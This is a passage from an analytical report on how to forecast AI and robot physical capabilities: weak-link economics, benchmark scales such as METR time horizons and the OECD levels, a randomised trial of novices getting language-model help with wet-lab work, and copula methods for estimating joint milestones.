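Tasks can also limit one another in quantity. Software that proposes a million experiments a day doesn't help much if the robots can run only a hundred. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the American economy. For a list of tasks, their production function is

Y = Z × [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

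Y₁ is how much of the first task gets done, α₁ is that task's importance, and Z is general productivity. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

The table shows how σ affects total output in an economy with two equally important tasks. Both tasks start at 1, so total output is also 1. One task then grows while the other stays the same.

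| σ | Output when one task grows tenfold | Output when that task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.33 | Unlimited |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, tasks that don't grow limit total output, however much the others grow. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, a tenfold increase in one task gives nearly all the benefit that unlimited growth in it would, and with twelve equally important tasks, unlimited growth in one would raise output by only about 4%. Kremer's model multiplies the tasks' success rates together, which is equivalent to a σ of 1. Output would normally have no limit at that value, but it does in his model because no success rate can exceed 100%.

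The evidence for 0.3 is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of published research that supports an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat such figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond by moving tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% in 2000 to about 3.0% despite an enormous increase in computing power, as we would expect if σ is low. But this evidence describes whole industries over many years. In a single laboratory, σ may be close to zero over a week and much higher after its builders have had a year to rearrange it.

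In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it estimates how many tasks firms automated each year by asking ChatGPT. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the weak-link assumption largely explains why economists expect so much less growth from AI than the people who build it do.

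### Automating some steps changes the others

A person who hands some steps to a machine has more time for the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) includes this effect in a model where task qualities multiply. Suppose a technician does ten steps in ten hours and succeeds at each 95% of the time, and a machine can do five of them with 93% success. If the extra time lets her reach 99% on the other five, the whole sequence succeeds 66% of the time instead of 60%. A benchmark comparing them step by step would miss this gain, because the machine is worse than she was at every step it took over.

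Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once or none, even if machines improve smoothly. Adoption could therefore stay at zero for years and then jump, even as component scores rise steadily. When the tasks in a job depend on one another, they argue, the common practice of averaging each task's exposure to automation overstates how many workers machines will displace.

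It also matters whether the automated steps are next to each other. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over unbroken runs, which they call chains. In the model, firms may give AI a step that people do better if it lies in the middle of a chain. This might happen because it avoids handovers between machines and people. If a laboratory automates the first six of twelve steps, the sample passes from machine to person once. If it automates every other step instead, the sample changes hands 11 times, and a technician has to stand by all day. In data on existing automation, Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

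### A kitchen cleaned in parts

The survey by Rivière and Denain gives an example of a task that robots have done only in pieces, cleaning a kitchen after a meal. No robot has done all three parts of it: loading and starting a dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and clearing debris from the cooking surfaces. Figure's humanoid loads dishes, adds detergent and starts the machine, about 40% slower than a person, but it can't handle small cutlery. Another robot, Sunday, has handled cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots have cleaned a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and stored items in cabinets.

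Rivière and Denain consider the dishwasher and countertop parts of kitchen cleaning close to "validated in lab", but they put the whole task a class lower because no single robot has combined the parts. Real kitchens also add conditions that the demonstrations left out, such as a dishwasher that is already nearly full or food that has dried onto a plate. A chart showing only the best result by any robot on each part would make the whole task look nearly ready.

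This is weaker evidence than a measured failure, since companies may not have attempted a complete clean. Rivière and Denain also treat missing integration differently for another task, carrying a person through a building. They class it as a pilot deployment, although no single robot has shown every ability it needs, because robots already work among the public in airports and hospitals. That seems reasonable, but it shows how much the classes depend on judgement when nobody has tested the whole task.

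Combining two working components can make a system worse, as Anthropic found when language models supervised a robot model. Multiplying the components' scores would not reveal this.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best measurements of the gap between knowing how to do a physical task and being able to do it come from a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial tested people rather than robots, so it is evidence about how far good advice can help when physical skill is missing.

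The participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

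Four people with language models (5.2%) succeeded at all three tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). On cell growing alone, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell growing was larger and statistically significant.

The models had been chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks, where frontier models outperform experts. Participants struggled partly with the physical work, and both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single language model, possibly because video shows technique better than text does. But the models also often gave participants wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task, errors a novice would struggle to recognise. A high score on a planning test doesn't guarantee a good plan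 for the next task, and that may also be true of ABC-Bench, where models wrote perfect robot code for one well-documented procedure.

The researchers' own forecasts show how a prediction for a whole sequence can fail. When they planned the trial, they assumed that people without language models would succeed at the three core tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time, which multiplies to 13% for all three. They also expected people who did well at growing cells to do well at producing the virus, which raised the forecast to 18.8%. For the group with language models, they assumed 40.4%. A separate survey of subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 12% without language models and 27% with them. Both groups did better at growing cells than the researchers had assumed, by about 2 percentage points without language models and 11 with them. But the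 other two tasks were much harder than anyone expected, so all of the forecasts for the full sequence were far too high.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with no effect or a large one.

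The trial also made the work easier than it would be in practice. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or carry the product of one task into the next. The main outcome therefore required success on each of several separate tasks, but didn't test whether participants could combine them. A full project would probably have had an even lower success rate. But newer models may give better advice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

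A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more positive result. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried a three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. An earlier version of the assistant, which could process video, repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. An experienced technician would have ignored this, but it badly confused the novices.

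### When one capability is enough

Weak components matter less when people can step in. Amazon's Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item, so one failure doesn't stop the rest of its work. In the twelve-step task, ten handling steps with a 5% failure rate would produce an average of one call for help every two runs. Each failure would add to a technician's work instead of ending the run. If a run takes an hour and each call takes five minutes, one technician could in theory look after 24 robots. Raising the handling score to 99% would cut the calls to one every ten runs, so in this case the component score predicts quite well how much labour the system needs.

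People can fill the gaps in what machines can do only if enough of them are available. In *GATE* (2025), an economy-wide model of AI automation, the faster workers move into the tasks that machines can't do, the less those tasks hold back output. Cotra's "self-sufficient AI population" has no human workers by definition, so nobody could fill its gaps.

Engineers can also remove a weak link by changing the robot's surroundings. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors at its largest fulfilment centre with robots. In the twelve-step task, a better layout that removed four of the ten handling steps would raise the success rate from 56% to 68% without any improvement in the robot. Such changes are more practical in a warehouse, where the owner can make them once and benefit for years, than in a home, where pans and furniture change and a family can't be expected to rebuild the kitchen around a robot.

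A capability that seems necessary for a task sometimes isn't. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. They were far from reliable, but a forecaster who had assumed these tasks required a sense of touch would have predicted them too late. Adding necessary conditions to a forecast can make it look more careful while introducing mistakes like this one.

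When capabilities can replace one another, the best one matters more than the worst. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier economic model, includes both effects because its inputs depend on one another and its final products compete. Research can work the same way. If twenty laboratories search for the same catalyst, only one has to succeed, though all the steps in its own process have to work.

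Component scores are also better for finding out what to fix. If a robot finishes 56% of its runs, the failures could come from any step. Whole-task tests are an inefficient way to find the cause, because most improvements barely change the total. A laboratory would need about 4,500 complete runs with each version of the software to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 56% to 59% that perfect planning brings. Testing the planning step alone would take roughly 150. Component scores were also more informative in the novice trial, where participants with language models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. This pattern was not visible in the final completion rates.

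Which kind of test to rely on therefore depends on the task and on the question.

| | Whole-task results matter more when | Component scores are enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Many steps must all succeed | One step accounts for most of the difficulty |
| Errors | They go unnoticed or can't be undone | The robot notices them and can try again |
| People | Nobody can step in | Somebody handles the exceptions |
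| Surroundings | The robot must take them as they are | Engineers can build them around the robot |
| Question | Can this system finish the job? | What should its developers improve next? |

A warehouse fits almost entirely in the right-hand column, and an unstaffed laboratory fits mostly in the left. A laboratory with a technician on call falls in between, and could move to the left-hand column during hours when no technician is available.

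### Do AI scientists lower the physical barriers to misuse?

The same disagreement appears in the debate about AI scientist agents, which are language-model systems that plan and direct experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that these agents may make catastrophic harm easier to cause unless developers add safeguards. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) warns that AI could make sophisticated biological expertise easier to obtain, and it also raises concerns about autonomous laboratories. King notes that nobody knows how much these capabilities increase the actual risk, because practical barriers remain.

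The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that both sides of the debate often confuse giving information with carrying out the work. Current agents are increasingly good at long-range planning and at directing robots in structured settings, but they still struggle with hands-on technique, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. They therefore lower the barriers much more for some people than for others. The paper's main concern is well-funded groups that can combine agents with suitable facilities.

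The twelve-step task shows why facilities matter so much. Suppose an agent raises planning success from 50% to 95%. In a laboratory where each handling step works 99.9% of the time, success on the whole task would rise from 49% to 92%. For a beginner who manages each handling step 70% of the time, it would rise from 1.4% to 2.6%. The success rate nearly doubles in both cases, but only the well-equipped laboratory gains a dependable process. The novice trial fits the beginner's case. Nobody in the trial had robots, so it has little bearing on the combination of agents and automated equipment that the position paper describes as more worrying.

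If harmful work requires every step in a process, blocking one step can stop it. King recommends several controls on the physical steps, including human approval for high-risk experiments, independent safety interlocks, and restrictions on what an AI system may buy or synthesise. The position paper also favours stronger screening by suppliers of synthetic material.

Some kinds of harm need only one capability. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they slow its benefits, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. His example is someone using an AI system with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The attacker would need no robots, so forecasters who assumed this danger required every physical capability would predict it too late.

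## Can different physical capabilities be put on one scale?

A forecaster needs a common scale to say that robot hands lag behind laboratory software. Raw success rates are a poor choice because a less adaptable robot can score higher. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and the Liverpool laboratory's workflow succeeded on about 99.5% of samples. But the Liverpool arm followed stored positions, while the folding robot had to handle cloth that rarely lies the same way twice.

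Researchers have proposed scales that measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, estimate an underlying capability from many test results, or describe levels of ability in words. Folding a T-shirt and running the Liverpool catalyst search are useful for testing these scales because the tasks are so different. Folding is a short, fiddly job for a pair of arms, while the catalyst search involves a week of planning, driving, handling and measuring.

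### How METR fits a time horizon

The research non-profit METR uses human time to compare AI systems on software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals attempt most of 170 tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that stops one very slow person from dominating. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, they fitted the curve

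P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. Because t is human time, the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent takes. The agent is usually several times faster than a person.

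Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the same curve gives about four minutes at 95% success and 35 seconds at 99%. The last two figures are extrapolations, since METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because measuring them would take many more tasks. Warehouses pay for robots that succeed more than 99% of the time, so a robot with a 50% horizon of hours might be reliable enough for commercial use only on jobs that take a person half a minute.

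METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that time horizons in other domains follow similar exponential trends but differ in absolute length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example from ordinary computer use, where the best systems of the time failed more than half of the tasks, which took people a median of 112 seconds each. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

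If two capabilities both double their horizons every six months but one starts 64 times lower, that one will reach any given horizon three years later. Even with a shared growth rate, a joint forecast therefore needs comparable starting points, which requires human time to mean the same thing in both domains.

### What counts as human time for a robot?

A person can fold a T-shirt with bare hands in well under a minute. But METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and the equivalent for a robot would be to time a person steering the robot's arms. Steering is slower than folding by hand, so the same robot would get a longer horizon. Both baselines are defensible. The steering baseline tests only the software, since the person and the software use the same body, while the bare-hands baseline tests the whole robot, including its grippers.

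METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. By the same rule, the DYNA robot that folded 850 napkins in 24 hours did one very short task 850 times. This is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't lengthen the robot's time horizon.

The Liverpool search is harder to place. Each batch of experiments depended on earlier results, so the search is one connected task that might take a person weeks. But most of the robot's work was moving vials, and each vial took it minutes. The search's horizon could be minutes or weeks, depending on where the tester draws the boundary of the task. A reaction or a measurement can also take just as long whoever started it, so timing the search from start to finish would count a slow instrument as a difficult task. A tester would have to count only the time people spent working.

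The measured length of a task also depends on which people the tester times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A chemist in a familiar laboratory would probably have a similar advantage over a newcomer.

Even an accurate measure of how long tasks take people would help only if longer tasks were harder for robots, which is doubtful. Stacking bowls and plugging in a charger both take a person a few seconds, but in the RoboDojo trials π0.5 often stacked the bowls and never plugged in the charger. Delivering a meal takes a person many minutes, and wheeled robots do it on real streets, yet robots remain unreliable at turning a key, which takes a person a moment. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the precision and contact a task requires predict a robot's failures better than the task's length does.

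### The statistical critique

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to the results.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In this range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI system. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures tried. Most of the improvement in prediction came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes,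 and for most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error.

This could mislead anyone looking for sudden progress, because a system whose ability rises steadily will cross a flat stretch quickly, and its horizon will seem to rise suddenly and then slow down. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the long exponential trend, but they warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than METR's current ones. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

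They also give five questions to ask of any scale like this:

- Do the tasks represent real work?
- Does one number for difficulty and one for capability describe the results well?
- Does the unit mean the same thing for every task, and can testers measure it accurately?
- Does the unit predict which tasks an AI system will fail?
- Do equal steps on the scale represent equal progress?

Their analysis covers only the last two questions and assumes favourable answers to the rest. Human time does well on the fourth question for software, except in the flat stretch. It did badly when METR tried video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

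They think robotics would benefit greatly from a scale the public can understand, but add that "the best task annotation may not be human time". They didn't test this on robots. The bowls and the charger suggest that they are right. The trouble with defining working time in a laboratory raises doubts about the third question as well.

The same curve-fitting works with other units. ManipulationNet's pegs fit their holes with clearances from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm, so a tester could report the tightest clearance at which a robot succeeds half the time. The unit might be the distance traveled before someone has to step in for a delivery robot, and the hours run unattended for a laboratory. Each would probably predict failures in its own field better than human time does. But human time was appealing because it gave different fields a common unit, and without one we can't say whether a clearance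 of 0.1 mm is ahead of or behind a distance of 10 km.

Nguyen and Fithian's last finding suggests a way around this problem. They estimated each AI system's ability directly from which tasks it passed, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well even where its time estimates are flawed, and if so, a measure of ability may not need to be expressed in human time.

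### An index built from overlapping tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such an index for general AI models, and Epoch AI now updates a version of it continuously. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small improvement then carries a model past most of them at once. The researchers observe only the scores. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the scores best.

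As an illustration, suppose a household handling test and a laboratory handling test both have a slope of 1. Robot A scores 50% on the household test and 27% on the laboratory test. Its capability must equal the difficulty of the household test and be one unit below that of the laboratory test, because σ(−1) is 27%. The laboratory test is therefore one unit harder. Robot B takes only the laboratory test and scores 50%, so it is one unit more capable than A. It should score σ(1), or 73%, on the household test.

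All of this depends on A having taken both tests. If A had taken only the household test and B only the laboratory test, both would have scored 50%, and the model would fit equally well whether B was far better or far worse than A. Every comparison between separate groups of tests relies on systems that took tests in both groups.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer of them. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their index, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The index agreed fairly well with METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). The paper's conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured two hours and 17 minutes.

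Language models have so many tests in common because any of them can take a written test. Robots can't share tests as easily, because a delivery robot has no arm to fold a T-shirt and an arm bolted to a bench can't cross a hospital. A model trained for one arm usually needs further training before it can control another. T-shirt folding and the Liverpool search can't yet go on an index of this kind, because Physical Intelligence's 95% comes from its own test and the Liverpool search was a job for one specially built laboratory. The rule about three benchmarks would probably exclude most robots.

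The closest thing to a link between the tests is π0.5, which completed 12.8% of its real-world attempts on RoboDojo and 85% of its attempts at LabVLA's laboratory tasks in familiar conditions. With both slopes set to 1, RoboDojo would be about 3.7 units harder than the laboratory tasks. LabVLA scored 86.5% on those tasks, so the formula predicts that it would score 14% on RoboDojo. There is little reason to trust this prediction, because π0.5 was trained differently for each test and so wasn't really the same system in both.

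Direct control could provide better links, since one language model can operate an arm, a vehicle and a laboratory instrument without retraining. But the index would then also measure the interface. In Anthropic's tests, giving Claude Mythos Preview a cursor for measuring distances raised its success rate from 6% to 32%. With a slope of 1, that is a gain of two units with no change in the model. Testers would have to use the same interface for every model, or record each combination of model and interface as a separate system.

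### Detecting acceleration

An index with no ceiling makes it easier to see whether progress is speeding up. On a percentage scale, steady progress can look like acceleration because low scores lie on the nearly exponential part of the logistic curve. A doubling time like Robocurve's is therefore compatible with capability rising linearly.

Ho and colleagues look for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to frontier capability over time, with the breakpoint chosen as part of the fit. They count it as an acceleration if the second line's slope is at least a set multiple of the first's. They tested the method on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it detected the change within two to three months.

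Noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up. This could easily happen with robots if those using a new language model improved quickly and the others didn't.

The method also raised many false alarms. On average, it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose an analyst checks 100 periods, ten of which contain a real acceleration, and the method catches nine of those. It will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so only about one alarm in five will be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

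In the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. This is 1.95 times as fast, just below the study's threshold of two. METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster in 2024, which makes the finding more believable, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

There is too little historical data on robots to use this method, which compares progress before and after a breakpoint. The RoboDojo leaderboard has existed only since the summer of 2026, so it can't show whether robot models are improving faster now than in 2024, though it can show that they are improving quickly.

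### The OECD's levels

Different abilities can be rated without shared tests if the levels are described in words. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, vision, manipulation and "robotic intelligence", which means coordinating perception, movement and decisions to act independently. A summary by Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists consciousness as a tenth. Each scale runs from level 1, which AI mastered long ago, to level 5, where AI matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD published the scales as a beta version.

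| Level | Typical manipulation tasks | Typical tasks for robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move cereal boxes from pre-taught positions into cases | Vacuum a floor |
| 2 | Put toy blocks into a container | Carry supplies around a hospital, pick fruit |
| 3 | Set a table, handle delicate materials | Help to assemble furniture |
| 4 | Unload a dishwasher | Steer a wheelchair round obstacles, cook with whatever is available |
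| 5 | Help a person to dress | Help a disabled person at home |

The OECD puts the best systems at level 2 on both scales. To qualify for a level, a system has to show most aspects of it consistently and reliably. The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024, so they predate the robot results of 2026. The manipulation rating draws on 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels. The OECD found no benchmark that covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively, so there is no agreed way to tell when a robot has reached either level.

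T-shirt folding probably belongs at level 2, which includes "some pliable materials" but treats elastic ones as a challenge. Folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home looks more like level 3. The Liverpool arm doesn't fit any single level. Following stored positions belongs at level 1, but the description of that level also mentions wide margins of error, and this arm worked to a fraction of a millimetre. Sliding an object into a tight spot is supposed to be a problem even for level 2 robots.

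The rest of the Liverpool system would also rate low. Its base drove around a mapped room, which is level 1 or 2 for robotic intelligence. Its search software solved a well-defined mathematical problem, which looks like level 1 for problem solving. These low ratings don't reflect the laboratory's results, a sixfold improvement in a catalyst in eight days, because the OECD's scales measure how closely a machine approaches the full range of a human ability. The Liverpool engineers succeeded by arranging the laboratory so that the system needed very little of that range.

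The levels also combine several conditions, which robots don't always meet in order. Steering a wheelchair around obstacles is a typical task for level 4, and autonomous wheelchairs already carry passengers at Narita Airport. Furniture assembly is at level 3, but Rivière and Denain put it in the lowest of their five classes. Part of the difference is that the OECD's robot only assists, so the Berkeley robot that held planks while a person drove the screws would arguably qualify for level 3.

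### Sixteen robot capabilities

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) give a finer breakdown. They used a language model to extract robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents and merge them into 16 capabilities, grouped in eight domains. They divide manipulation, for example, into grasping, dexterous in-hand movement, tool use, and handling complex objects such as soft ones.

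T-shirt folding needs perhaps four of the 16 items on the list: grasping, handling soft objects, vision and some planning. The Liverpool search needs at least seven, because its robot had to grasp objects, drive around, locate itself, plan routes, feel for its reference cubes, monitor its supplies and carry out a long mission. But no item covers choosing the next experiment. The closest is "task and functional reasoning", which would put the search software in the same category as a household robot's common sense.

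Sartor and colleagues combined 16 robot capabilities into one measure of which jobs robots could affect, without rating how well robots perform. A language model scored how closely each capability relates to each of 52 abilities that people use at work, such as finger dexterity. The researchers then added up the 16 scores for each ability. A job's exposure is the average of these totals, weighted by how much the job relies on each ability. Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators have the highest exposure and university teachers of foreign languages the lowest. The researchers describe the result as an upper limit on where robots could matter, and as a ranking rather than an absolute measure.

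Scientists score 0.71 standard deviations below average on the robotics index and 0.93 above average on a comparable index for language-based AI. The occupational data describe a scientist's whole job, but a laboratory can hand its bench work to machines without automating the scientist. A forecaster who looked only at the robotics index might therefore underrate the importance of automated laboratories.

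Because the index adds up capabilities, it can understate how much a job depends on any one of them. When Sartor and colleagues removed grasping, the average job moved by only 1.5 percentile points in the ranking, because other capabilities relate to the same human abilities. A real warehouse job would be affected more than that if robots couldn't grasp. Removing the whole manipulation domain had 2.5 times as much effect as removing its four capabilities separately. The researchers acknowledge that the index can't represent a task that requires several capabilities at once, which is the kind of task that matters for joint forecasts.

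### One number or a profile?

A single number implies that a more capable system does better at everything. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the score always rises with capability, so the formula predicts that the higher-ranked of two systems will score higher on every benchmark. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra has a higher average than DM0.5 but does worse on three of the five abilities, including precision. A laboratory that had to insert tubes into narrow holes would choose the wrong system if it went by the average.

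Language models show the same pattern more mildly. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required vision. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index still explained about 81% of the variation on average, so a single number loses some information but is clearly useful. It took hundreds of overlapping results to show this, and robotics doesn't yet have that many.

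Average scores can be even more misleading when a job needs every capability. Suppose one system succeeds 63% of the time at each of planning, handling and measurement, and another succeeds 90% of the time at planning and handling but only 9% at measurement. Both average 63%. If the job needs each step once and failures are independent, the first system finishes it 25% of the time and the second 7%.

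A real index may have the same weakness. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* combines the nine abilities into a total gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office work has the smallest gap, followed by production and by food preparation and serving. Jobs with a lot of non-standardised physical activity have larger gaps. Production work may have a small gap because it demands little in most of the nine areas, which keeps the total low even if manipulation alone would prevent a machine from doing the job. Anyone using the index to predict automation would need to see the nine gaps separately, and the OECD says the index isn't a forecast of job losses.

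Averaging levels is worse than averaging percentages, because the level numbers are only labels. A robot at levels 2 and 4 and another at levels 3 and 3 both average 3. If each level is twice as hard to reach as the one before, we could relabel the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the first robot would average 5 and the second 4. If the early steps up are the harder ones, different labels would put the second robot ahead. The OECD's descriptions don't establish which labels are right.

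For the same reason, nobody can extrapolate a level. A robot rated 2 might have barely reached that level or might be about to leave it. Manipulation could improve for years without any change in its level and then move up within months. Estimating a trend requires enough measurements that can show small improvements, and splitting the data into a profile leaves fewer results for each part. Ho and colleagues could estimate their annual trend to within about 20% because they pooled 38 benchmarks. RoboDojo's five abilities each have only a few months of scores on 6 to 12 tasks.

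On present evidence, a profile that scores each physical capability separately is better than a single number, provided each capability has its own continuous measure, such as the smallest clearance at which a robot can insert a part or the hours an automated laboratory can run without help. A single number would be justified only if systems that were good at one capability were reliably good at the others, and so far they are not. Pooling tests of the same capability into an index makes sense where the same systems have taken several of them.

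A profile with separate trends for grasping, navigation and fault recovery wouldn't give the probability that one laboratory has all three by 2030, however finely each was measured.

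## How is the chance of several milestones being reached together estimated?

A laboratory could probably run for weeks without staff if robots could handle unfamiliar labware, a mobile base could navigate without fixed markers, and software could recover from most faults. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these milestones a 50% chance of being reached by 2035. Those three probabilities don't determine the chance that all three will be reached by then. (The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

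### The widest possible range

Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, explains the limits by imagining 100 futures. If one event happens in 50 of them and another in 60, that makes 110 occurrences in 100 futures, so at least ten futures must contain both. No more than 50 can, because the first event happens in only 50. For any two events with probabilities a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

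This range is narrow when both events are likely. If their chances are 90% and 95%, the chance of both is between 85% and 90%. The range is also narrow for two events at 5% each, from 0% to 5%, but a forecaster who assumed they were independent would estimate the chance of both at 0.25%. If that assumption were wrong, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 20.

For three events with probabilities a, b and c, the lower limit is a + b + c − 2, or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is the smallest of the three probabilities. The probability of reaching all three laboratory milestones could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A probability near 0% would require the milestones to hinder one another, perhaps by competing for the same few engineers. If they share causes or help one another, the probability should lie between 12.5%, the figure for independence (0.5³), and 50%.

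### Choosing a number inside the range

A copula is a rule for how several uncertain quantities vary together, and it leaves the probability of each one unchanged. The Gaussian copula gives each milestone a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the milestone arrives by 2035 if its score is above zero. Half of the curve lies above zero, so each milestone keeps its 50% chance. For a milestone with a 20% chance, the forecaster raises the cut-off until only a fifth of the curve lies above it.

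She then links the scores. At a correlation of 0 they have nothing to do with one another, and at 1 they are identical. At 0.7, a high score for one milestone usually comes with high scores for the others. When all three milestones have a 50% chance, there is an exact formula:

P(all three) = 1/8 + (arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃) / 4π

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second scores, and the angles are in radians. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits the formula to a 1953 paper by David. If every correlation is 0.7, each arcsine is 0.775, and the joint probability is 0.125 + 0.185, or 31%. If every correlation is 0.5, the formula gives exactly 25%, which agrees with a numerical calculation in *Calculations involving the multivariate normal and multivariate t distributions* (2017). For individual probabilities other than 50%, the forecaster generally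 needs a computer.

Few people have any intuition about correlations between hidden scores, so it is easier to ask how likely a second milestone is if the first is reached. The table converts the answer into a correlation and a chance of reaching all three milestones.

| Chance of the second, if the first arrives | Correlation | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 20% |
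| 75% | 0.71 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 42.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

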